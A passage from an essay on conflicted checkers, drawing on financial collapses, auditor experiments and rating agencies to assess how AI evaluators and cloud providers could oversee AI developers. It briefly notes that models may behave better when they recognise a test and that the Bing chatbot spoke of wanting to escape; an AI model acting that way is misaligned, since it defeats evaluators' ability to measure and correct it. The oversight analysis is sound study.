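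Majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2012) reconstructed that week from interviews and more than 243,000 documents. On Wednesday 26 October, MF Global reported that its customer accounts held about $1 billion more than required, using a calculation the rules allowed. Its internal records showed only $21.5 million of its own money in the accounts. An assistant treasurer still authorised $615 million in transfers out of them that day, so most of the money had to come from customers.

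On Friday, MF Global needed to repay an overdraft of about $175 million at JPMorgan Chase in London. The bank had refused to help sell some $5 billion in bonds before MF Global repaid the overdraft. The assistant treasurer moved $200 million from a customer account to one of the company's own accounts, then sent $175 million from there to London.

JPMorgan noticed because it also held some of the customer accounts. Its chief risk officer phoned Corzine, and the bank asked for a signed letter stating that the transfers complied with the rules on customer money. MF Global's lawyers asked for a narrower letter, and JPMorgan revised it twice, but nobody at MF Global signed it.

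JPMorgan saw the problem and raised it with MF Global's management, but the suspicious transfer had repaid a debt to JPMorgan itself. A bank with nothing to gain might have insisted on an answer before accepting the money.

The shortfall also came to the attention of an insider, a controller who calculated on Friday that the customer accounts had been more than $300 million short at Thursday's close. An accountant in the treasury department told him that five transfers had been recorded incorrectly. The controller added back $540 million and filed a statement showing a surplus of about $200 million, although he had not yet received documents supporting the change. He had the records and enough expertise to notice the gap, but he relied on the department that had moved the money to explain it.

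The SEC and CFTC met the company's executives on Thursday, and the exchange operator CME sent auditors to review the accounts. CME ordered the company to get written approval before withdrawing any more of its own equity. The $200 million transfer took place the next day. On Friday evening an employee gave the CFTC three computer discs of account data. The agency did not fully review them at the time, but it later concluded from the company's records that customer money had been missing since Wednesday. The committee's staff found that the SEC and CFTC had failed to share critical information with each other.

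SIPC's *Status Update From The Office Of James W. Giddens* (2012), by the trustee who liquidated the broker, confirms that the shortfall began that Wednesday and grew until the bankruptcy on Monday. It reached about $1.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The MF Global Bankruptcy* attributes about $900 million to US accounts and $700 million to customers' trading on foreign exchanges. Much of the money eventually came back. The Forward's *Jon Corzine Slammed in Report on Collapse of MF Global* says that by 2013 the trustee expected to recover at least 93% of customers' funds.

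Separate accounts did not protect these customers because the company could empty the accounts without anyone else's consent. An independent custodian with a duty to question withdrawals might have stopped the transfers on Wednesday, when the shortfall was still below $300 million.

### Archegos and its many brokers

Archegos managed the personal fortune of the investor Bill Hwang. It bet on share prices mainly through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client if a share rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The client puts down a deposit, called initial margin, in case it cannot pay. Archegos had swaps and loans with at least eight banks.

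In late March 2021, several of its largest holdings fell sharply and it could not meet the banks' demands for cash. On the evening of 25 March it told them that it had $120 billion in positions, counting bets on rises and falls together, and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. The banks' losses varied widely:

| Bank | Loss |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | About $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | About $2.9 billion |
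| Morgan Stanley | About $1 billion |
| UBS | About $774 million |
| Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo | Immaterial, according to the banks |

These figures come from Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's directors after more than 80 interviews. Each bank knew what Archegos held with it but not elsewhere. Archegos refused to answer specific questions about its positions at other banks, but it told Credit Suisse that its portfolio at the bank was typical of the whole and that it preferred to spread each purchase among its main brokers.

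Credit Suisse's staff recognised the danger, even though the separation between banks hid its size. In February 2021 an analyst warned that if one of Archegos's big holdings ran into trouble, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously". A second analyst, in a separate department, told his supervisors to assume that Archegos had the same large positions at other banks. The bank did not insist on more information, and nobody raised the point when a committee of senior managers discussed Archegos on 8 March.

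Competition among the banks also weakened their safeguards. In 2019 Archegos pointed out that another broker charged less, and Credit Suisse cut the initial margin on its swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. This deposit stayed fixed in dollars even if the shares rose. For example, a client might open a $100 million position with a $7.5 million deposit. If the shares doubled and the client withdrew its gains, the bank would still have only $7.5 million to protect a $200 million position, or 3.75%.

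By February 2021, Archegos would have owed Credit Suisse another $3 billion in margin if the bank had applied to its swaps the rules it already applied to its ordinary share purchases. The manager responsible asked for a gentler proposal, and Archegos ignored the resulting request for about $1.3 billion. When risk staff had earlier suggested a deposit of $1 billion, the same manager replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". That business had brought the bank about $16 million in revenue in 2020. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid out $2.4 billion in gains that Archegos was entitled to withdraw. It could have demanded more margin at three days' notice, but its staff regarded that as a "nuclear" option.

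Credit Suisse had functional separation on paper. One risk team worked inside the business, and another was independent of it and set limits on how much the bank could lose. But the head of the team inside the business had previously been responsible for selling services to Archegos. When Archegos exceeded its limits, the independent team agreed to test the portfolio against a milder market fall, and Archegos still exceeded the limits. The same person also held two senior risk posts, one covering the investment bank and one its UK companies, which could have provided separate reviews if different people had held them.

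Even after Archegos defaulted, the banks did not share their positions. On each joint call, their lawyers read a script saying that no broker could disclose what it held. Some of the banks discussed sending their positions to an independent third party that would limit sales of the shares they had in common. Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs declined to take part, and Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura agreed to coordinate their own sales.

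Missing information cannot fully explain Credit Suisse's loss, because its competitors lacked information too and some lost almost nothing. Archegos had told the bank in October 2020 that all its other brokers already adjusted their margins as risks changed. Paul, Weiss concluded that Credit Suisse had enough information to reduce the danger, even though Archegos had probably deceived it. The firm worked for the bank's directors and had access to Credit Suisse's documents but not its rivals', so its report contains little about why the others did better.

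A single broker would have seen all of Archegos's positions, but it might have been even more reluctant to challenge such an important client. Alternatively, the banks could have stayed separate while a regulator or other trusted body added up their reports. Cloud providers that each see only part of a developer's training could report to a common authority in the same way.

### Why collapses do not give a failure rate

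A detailed investigation can establish a mechanism, such as how customers' money at MF Global ended up paying the firm's overdraft, but it cannot show how often combining functions leads to failure, because integrated firms that stay out of trouble rarely attract a public inquiry.

The share of collapsed firms that combined trading with custody can be misleading unless it is compared with the share of all firms that did so. Suppose 800 of an industry's 1,000 firms combined the two, and four of them collapsed, as did one of the other 200. Four of the five collapsed firms would have combined trading with custody, but the failure rate would be 0.5% in both groups, so the combination would have made no difference.

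Futures brokers had held their customers' money for decades before MF Global failed. According to Agri-Pulse's *House Report Outlines MF Global Collapse*, Spencer Bachus, who chaired the House committee, said MF Global's customers were the first in the history of the US futures industry to lose money because customer funds were mishandled. If he was right, the arrangement had a good record despite its obvious weakness, but that record covers only customers' losses. It would not include a broker that borrowed from customer accounts and returned the money in time, and such a broker might never have been caught.

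Cases where separation worked are also hard to count, because a custodian that refuses an improper transfer may prevent a collapse without anyone outside the two companies hearing about it.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators who know Madoff ran a fraud can pick out the six complaints that pointed to it. To judge how easily the SEC could have recognised them at the time, one would also need to know how many equally alarming complaints it received about honest firms. The same would apply when judging a cloud provider or evaluator that ignored a warning about an AI model.

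## Experiments and statistical studies of conflicted checkers

Case histories cannot show how often conflicted checkers fail. Experiments give a better idea, because researchers can change who chooses or pays a checker and see whether the reports change. Statistical studies cover more firms and longer periods, but the firms that combine two functions may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

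Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm may audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for filing a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants often paid less for an audit than a proper one cost to carry out. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements.

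The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

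Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors who invent a reading tend to put it slightly below the legal limit, where it attracts little attention. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, these were the shares of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| Plants | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

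Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded this limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the table shows that some auditors still made up numbers.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore cannot explain the change.

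Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few plants under the old rules that had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

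The experiment's main weakness is that it introduced the new rules together, so their effects cannot be separated. Duflo and colleagues argue that each rule needs the others to work. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings. Even with re-checks, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient if plants kept choosing them.

There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. The pollution that auditors reported under these rules jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after one of their clients in that group had been re-checked. Those plants still chose and paid their own auditors, so re-checking may help without the other changes. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and none of it comes from a random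 comparison.

### Choosing auditors by lot in Italy

A 2011 law changed how Italian towns get their auditors but left most of the audit process alone. Town councils used to appoint the professionals who review municipal accounts. Now a computer draws them at random from a regional list. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, which happened at different times between 2012 and 2015 for reasons unrelated to the town's finances. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that had not.

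The draw broke up many close relationships between auditors and towns. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) reports that before the reform, 57% of auditors had served a second term in the same town, 31% lived in the town they audited, and about 7% had the same surname as a local politician. All three shares then fell to about 1% or less.

Two research teams found opposite effects on the towns' accounts. Vannutelli found that net budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9% because towns collected over 20% more property tax, apparently by pursuing people who had not been paying. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, found that reported surpluses fell and that more towns showed signs of financial distress. They concluded that the new auditors had stopped towns from making their finances look better than they were.

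Barone and colleagues supported this reading with Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit should come first in genuine figures. Invented figures tend to depart from this pattern. The reform did not change how closely towns' figures fit the prediction in Italy as a whole, but the fit improved in central and southern Italy.

Both studies present their results as a success for independent auditors, but the surplus cannot show whether auditing improved if a higher surplus is taken to mean more discipline and a lower one more honesty. In Gujarat, the colleges' readings showed whether auditing had improved, but Italy had no similar check.

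Vannutelli's estimate is probably the more reliable of the two. It compares each reformed town only with towns still waiting for the reform, which avoids a known bias in studies of staggered changes. It also leaves out Italy's autonomous regions, some of which Barone and colleagues used for comparison even though these regions set their own fiscal rules. However, the waiting towns were an imperfect comparison, because Vannutelli found that when a neighbour got a new auditor, they changed their behaviour by about 60% as much as the reformed towns did.

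Two patterns suggest why choosing the auditor matters. The effects were concentrated in towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away, and they were larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still have hoped for reappointment. In an earlier summary, Vannutelli reports that the benefits also grew with the auditor's expertise, so randomly replacing a knowledgeable friend with a stranger may help less if the stranger lacks expertise.

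In 2019, during budget negotiations with the national government, the large towns reversed part of the reform by winning back the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

### Bias without a bribe

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An auditor who sincerely believes a client's figures would not see any bribe to refuse or misconduct to report. Economists' models of collusion usually assume instead that a dishonest checker knows the truth and hides it.

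Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors judge a company's accounts more favorably when they imagine working for that company. The participants were 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which accounting standards gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

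Nobody's fee or career depended on the answers, so the difference came from imagining a different client. The auditors also had reason to be careful. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the difference between the groups was too small to be statistically significant when the auditors gave their own valuations.

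Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments, each with 112 people who were not professional auditors. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, and each had an agent to advise them. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. An agent earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

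In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both had the same documents and a reason to be accurate. Some agents got a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for future work from the client. These differences in incentives had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates.

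The agents knew they might be biased but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the other experiment, a gap of about $5 million remained even when every agent received a flat fee. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but with so few people this could have been chance.

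The same problem limits the finding about pay. Each experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiments do show that a flat fee isn't enough to make a client's adviser impartial. But these agents had been arguing for one side, whereas an auditor assigned by a regulator starts without a side. That may be one reason flat fees were part of a successful reform in Gujarat.

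Conflicts of interest in AI evaluation are worrying when the evidence is open to interpretation. An evaluator who has spent months helping a developer fix a model may honestly see a suspicious answer as a misunderstanding. Penalties for lying would not correct that judgement, but a second opinion from someone who had never worked with the developer might.

### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Critics of this "issuer-pays" model say that an agency will give generous ratings to a company that can switch to another agency.

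Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave the same bonds during and after the four years when only Moody's charged issuers. During those years, S&P's ratings were lower. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

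Jiang and colleagues found that S&P became more generous only where it had more to gain, with bonds that would bring in larger fees or whose issuers had weaker credit. This pattern strengthens the case, but the study covers one change at one agency half a century ago. The higher ratings were also not necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before.

Later comparisons support the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

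Griffin and Tang studied two teams inside one rating agency. One team rated complex debt securities, and the other monitored them after they were sold. The monitoring team was less commercially minded and judged the securities more accurately. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. Separating the two functions therefore produced better information within a single company, but investors were relying on the rating team's judgements.

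Ownership can influence ratings too. The investment firms Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found that Moody's rated companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size of the shareholders' investment and how long they had held it. The study covers only two shareholders and one agency, so the result may not apply widely, but it suggests that a minority owner can influence a checker without controlling it. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI, which ranks AI models, raises a similar concern.

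*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that issuer-pays ratings are clearer and less biased than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. It does not show that they set the ratings at the right level, because an agency could rate every security too generously and still rank them correctly.

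Regulators often require banks and insurers to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so these investors may want a risky, high-yielding bond to get a good rating. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Changing who pays can therefore replace one bias with another. If business customers paid for AI evaluations, they might prefer an evaluator that approved the models they already wanted to use.

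### Fraud, leaks and lenient inspections

US investment advisers must disclose certain conflicts of interest and past offences to the SEC. Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, found that these disclosures could have given investors some warning of fraud. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of fraud cases and over 40% of the money lost.

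This kind of warning helps inspectors decide which firms to inspect, but it is weak evidence against any one firm. Suppose 100 of 10,000 firms commit fraud. The 500 firms rated riskiest (the top 5%) would include 29 fraudulent firms and 471 honest ones. The other 71 fraudulent firms would be among those rated safer.

The prediction used past violations and how closely others monitored the firm, as well as conflicts of interest. Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) returned to the question and found that these disclosures still helped to predict fraud. Fraud by a rogue employee was easier to predict than fraud by a whole firm, so the disclosures are less useful if the main concern is a company whose management hides its failures.

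One result seems to count against separation: having custody of clients' assets did not significantly predict fraud, according to *Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers*, an AnalystPrep study guide that summarises the research. The custody rule may partly explain this, because it subjects these advisers to outside checks and covers many who never hold the assets themselves. Such studies can also count only discovered frauds.

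Other research concerns information that leaks across internal barriers. Many prime brokers belong to banks that also lend to companies, and a new loan can move a company's share price. In a 2020 study, Kumar, Mullally, Ray and Tang found that hedge funds traded unusually heavily in the shares of companies that were about to announce a loan from the funds' own prime broker, and that these trades did better than the funds' other trades. The researchers inferred the leaks from trading patterns rather than observing them directly. If they are right, written rules did not stop banks from sharing information with valuable clients. A barrier between a cloud company's investment staff and its model builders might leak in the same way.

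In parts of the US, private garages test vehicles' emissions on the government's behalf, and a garage may be lenient with motorists who buy other services from it. A 2013 study of such tests by Pierce and Toffel found that a garage's strictness depended on the range of services it sold and on how the business was run. But motorists can choose their garage, so those looking for an easy pass may also influence the results.

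### Combined businesses that did not mislead customers

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 stopped US commercial banks from selling companies' securities to the public. Supporters of the law believed that banks had sold poor securities to unsuspecting investors, sometimes so that a struggling company could repay its loan from the same bank. In 1994 Kroszner and Rajan tested this by comparing securities that commercial banks had sold before the law with similar ones sold by specialised investment banks. The commercial banks' securities defaulted less often.

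This is among the best evidence against compulsory separation, because it covers what eventually happened to the securities. The likely explanation is that investors knew about the conflict. They would have been wary of buying an obscure company's bonds from a bank that might be trying to recover a loan, so the banks mostly sold the bonds of safer companies.

A second study by Kroszner and Rajan, in 1997, supports this explanation. Some banks had sold securities through an internal department and others through a separately incorporated affiliate. Investors paid less for securities from the internal departments, although those securities looked slightly safer. Their suspicion encouraged banks to move towards using affiliates over time, which brought some separation of functions without any law requiring it.

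Buyers of securities could protect themselves by refusing to pay full price, but people who are not an AI developer's customers cannot protect themselves this way. The banking result therefore applies best to faults that customers would notice and care about, such as poor accuracy.

The other well-known negative result concerns auditors who also sell consulting. When auditors doubt that a company will survive another year, they must say so in a "going-concern" opinion, which clients dislike. In a 2002 study of financially distressed US companies, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no significant link between the size of an auditor's consulting fees and its willingness to issue this warning. They thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation might outweigh the attraction of the fees.

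This study examined a clear and costly decision, so it is more convincing than a survey of opinions. But companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Rare cases in which an auditor gives in to one enormous client would also barely affect an average. In the same year, after Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Lawmakers were responding to the scandal, while the statistical evidence remained unsettled.

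The result is hard to reconcile with the approval rates Moore and colleagues found unless something outside the relationship kept the real auditors honest. Lawsuits are a plausible explanation. AI evaluators face less pressure from lawsuits, since few courts have decided what an evaluator owes to people harmed by a model it approved.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Even honest checkers with no conflict of interest may miss the same faults. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. This method would work extremely well if the programs failed independently.

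Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

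Using two universities did not prevent this, as every shared fault the researchers examined affected programs from both. Four students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. The researchers did not blame the instructions, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people tended to make mistakes in the same places.

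The experiment used students and one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the voting method criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the same problem and the same number of tests, with models from several companies and three programming languages:

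| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more should fail together by chance | About 127 | About 115 |
| Tests on which two or more did | 1,255 | 429 |

The AI agents' programs also failed on the same tests far more often than chance would explain. Many drew the wrong kind of circle around three points, and this mistake appeared in programs from different companies' models and in all three languages. In more than half of the pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed exactly the same set of tests.

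Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failed tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures, and voting was good at correcting those. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 tests.

The interceptor problem is only one task, and the models may have seen discussions of it in their training data. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. Groups of three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model achieved less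 than 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

Part of this overlap may arise because some tests are harder than others, which the calculation of the overlap expected under independence only partly accounts for. The cause makes little practical difference, since a check that misses the hard cases doesn't help with them.

These results mean that the beta factor, the share of misses with a common cause, can be large even when the checkers have different employers and no reason to lie. For example, two AI evaluators that use the same model to write or grade their tests might make the same mistakes.

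### Which feature matters most

The evidence is strongest for re-checking a sample of the checker's work and weakest for changing who owns the checker. No study has compared all the options directly, so this ranking depends on piecing together different kinds of evidence:

| Feature | Evidence that it matters | Evidence against, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Re-checking | Auditors in Gujarat became more accurate after re-checks, and more so when accuracy affected their pay | Only the full package had a randomised test |
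| Choice of checker | Random assignment in Italy ended close ties and changed towns' accounts | Researchers disagree about whether reported surpluses rose or fell |
| Payment | S&P's ratings rose after it began charging issuers | Flat fees did not remove bias in the laboratory, and investor-paid ratings have a bias of their own |
| Ownership | Moody's was kinder to companies its main shareholders had invested in | Securities sold by combined banks before 1933 defaulted less often |

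Re-checking has another advantage, which is that it reveals whether any other reform is working. Gujarat had that evidence and Italy did not.

Who chooses the checker is probably the next most important factor. A checker who can lose a client by being strict has a reason to be lenient, however the client pays. Taking the choice away from the client also weakens personal ties, which a flat fee does not do. Payment matters most when it rewards accuracy, but that requires a re-check to measure accuracy against.

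The case for restricting ownership is weaker, but the studies do not show that ownership is harmless. They mostly cover markets where customers knew about the conflict or where auditors could face lawsuits. An integrated company could also resist the other reforms. If a developer owns its evaluator, for example, a regulator cannot easily assign that evaluator to a competitor.

### How far this carries over to AI evaluation

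Some AI evaluation results are at least as easy to re-check as a plant's chimney emissions. Emissions may change between the audit and the re-check, which in Gujarat typically came ten days later, whereas a second evaluator can run the same test on an identical copy of the model. This would work, for example, for measuring how often a model gives dangerous instructions in response to a fixed list of requests, or for checking whether the developer reported its test scores accurately.

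Re-checking works less well when the result depends on judgement. Pollution has a legal limit in milligrams per cubic metre, but there is no agreed measure of how deceptive a model may be. In such cases, re-checking would show how much evaluators' judgements vary and whether those with ties to the developer are consistently more lenient, but it would not always show who is right.

Repeating the same test also cannot catch a fault that the test was not designed to find. The colleges in Gujarat looked for the same pollutants as the auditors, so both would have missed any pollutant that wasn't on the list. A re-check therefore protects mainly against dishonest or careless evaluators. To find unfamiliar dangers, the second evaluator would need the freedom to run different tests.

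Auditors in Gujarat also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly that day and switch them off afterwards. AI models can likewise behave better when they recognise a test. Unannounced testing does not solve this, because a model may recognise the test from its content.

Gujarat's regulator could punish plants for what the auditors reported. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Accurate reports probably led to less pollution only because plants expected to be punished. In most countries no regulator has similar powers over AI models, so better evaluations might inform the public without changing what developers do.

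Random assignment also needs enough qualified checkers. The Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, and more of them wanted to join than it could use, partly because it paid well. Few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and some of them specialise in a single danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some proposals would fund AI evaluators from a common pool. Gujarat's experience suggests that such a pool would have to cover the full cost of the work, because cheap audits there were often not real.

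Duflo and colleagues mention another way to monitor checkers, from a theoretical paper by Rahman. Whoever hires the checker secretly changes something and sees whether the checker reports it. This was unnecessary in Gujarat because pollution varied enough on its own. An AI regulator could use this method by giving evaluators a model with a planted fault, without telling them which model it was. An evaluator that repeatedly found such faults in practice runs but reported none in its clients' models would deserve a closer look.

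## Whether cloud and chip suppliers have acted as checks

Cloud providers and chip makers sell computing power, and any checking they do on AI developers is either a by-product of that business or required by a government. Few instances of such checking are public. The best-known cases of a cloud company acting against a customer did not involve AI developers, and outsiders usually found the problem first.

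### What a provider can observe

A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, how many AI accelerators the customer rents and how heavily it uses them. In 2024 Heim and colleagues gave the first full account of how governments could use this position. They proposed that providers secure developers' models against theft, keep records, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by restricting access.

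Providers already keep records and can easily shut down a whole account, a measure Heim and colleagues describe as "widely used". But a provider usually cannot shut down one dangerous model and leave the rest of the developer's work running, because it would have to look at the customer's code or data to find the model. It could reduce the customer's computing capacity or slow its access, but this would also affect harmless work, which gives the provider another reason to hesitate.

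The provider's view is limited partly because it shares responsibility for security with its customers. It protects the building, the hardware and the network, while the customer controls the software and data on the machines it rents. Contracts commonly restrict when the provider's staff may look at that data, and encryption can make it unreadable to them. A newer method, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted in memory while the chip works on it, so even the provider running the machine cannot read it.

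These protections serve a good purpose, since few banks or hospitals would rent computers from a company whose staff could read their files. Confidential computing might eventually help inspectors too. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use it to prove what data it trained a model on, or that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing the model.

Cloud companies that invest in developers can learn much more through their partnership agreements, as the US competition agency found.

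### Proposals to make providers inspectors

Later work has tried to turn the general idea into procedures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of how much computing a provider has given each customer, based on billing records, usage figures and logs of which machines the customer used. It takes its calculation from Heim and colleagues:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

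Suppose a developer rents 40,000 accelerators for 90 days. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the developer uses 40% of that capacity on average. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. If the developer divided the work equally between two providers, each would count only 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. The proposal therefore says the audits would probably need a system through which providers share information.

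*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes going further than audits. Providers would have to identify large customers, collect descriptions of their planned AI projects, refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they had not verified, and report suspicious activity. Government inspectors would check the providers' records and systems. These inspections would matter most for a provider that owned a developer or depended on one for much of its income.

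A provider can also compare what customers say with what the machines are doing. Large training runs use a lot of electricity for long periods, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. An inspector would have reason to doubt that, even without seeing any code. But developers may learn to train models across many small clusters, which would be harder to find. Whistleblowers or a system that tracked each chip from the factory onwards could still expose this.

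Misuse of a finished model is harder to recognise from computing patterns. A criminal searching software for weaknesses might use an unusual amount of computing, but according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, the amount would probably not always be unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice. The paper also cites a technology policy group's objection that customer checks would conflict with privacy rules.

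All these methods measure the size and type of a customer's work, so they would not reveal a dangerous fault in the model itself.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a more direct check, a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes they set up in 2021, according to an account Microsoft gave in 2023. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Under this process, reviewers investigated the capabilities of several frontier models, including GPT-4.

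Microsoft reportedly bypassed the board when it tested GPT-4 in India in 2022. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an account of the test from The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, which was based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to that account, Microsoft quietly tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India, although OpenAI had advised against the test and the board had not cleared it. One of OpenAI's directors heard about it only informally.

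The Bing chatbot's bad behavior became widely known in February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered the chatbot months earlier. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes a further warning from OpenAI about the risks of putting its unreleased model into Bing.

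In this case the developer urged caution and its cloud supplier, Microsoft, went ahead. Microsoft was also an investor in OpenAI and owned Bing, the search engine that would gain from the model. It had the information needed to check the model well, but also a strong commercial reason to release the product. The board had a procedure for reviewing the model, but Microsoft controlled Bing and could start the test without that review.

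Separate ownership may still have helped the facts come out, because people at OpenAI knew that Microsoft had gone around the board, and they could tell OpenAI's own directors. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the episode was one of the red flags that led those directors to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days in 2023. The dismissal came too late to help the users in India. This is only one episode, and the board may have delayed or changed other releases without anyone announcing it.

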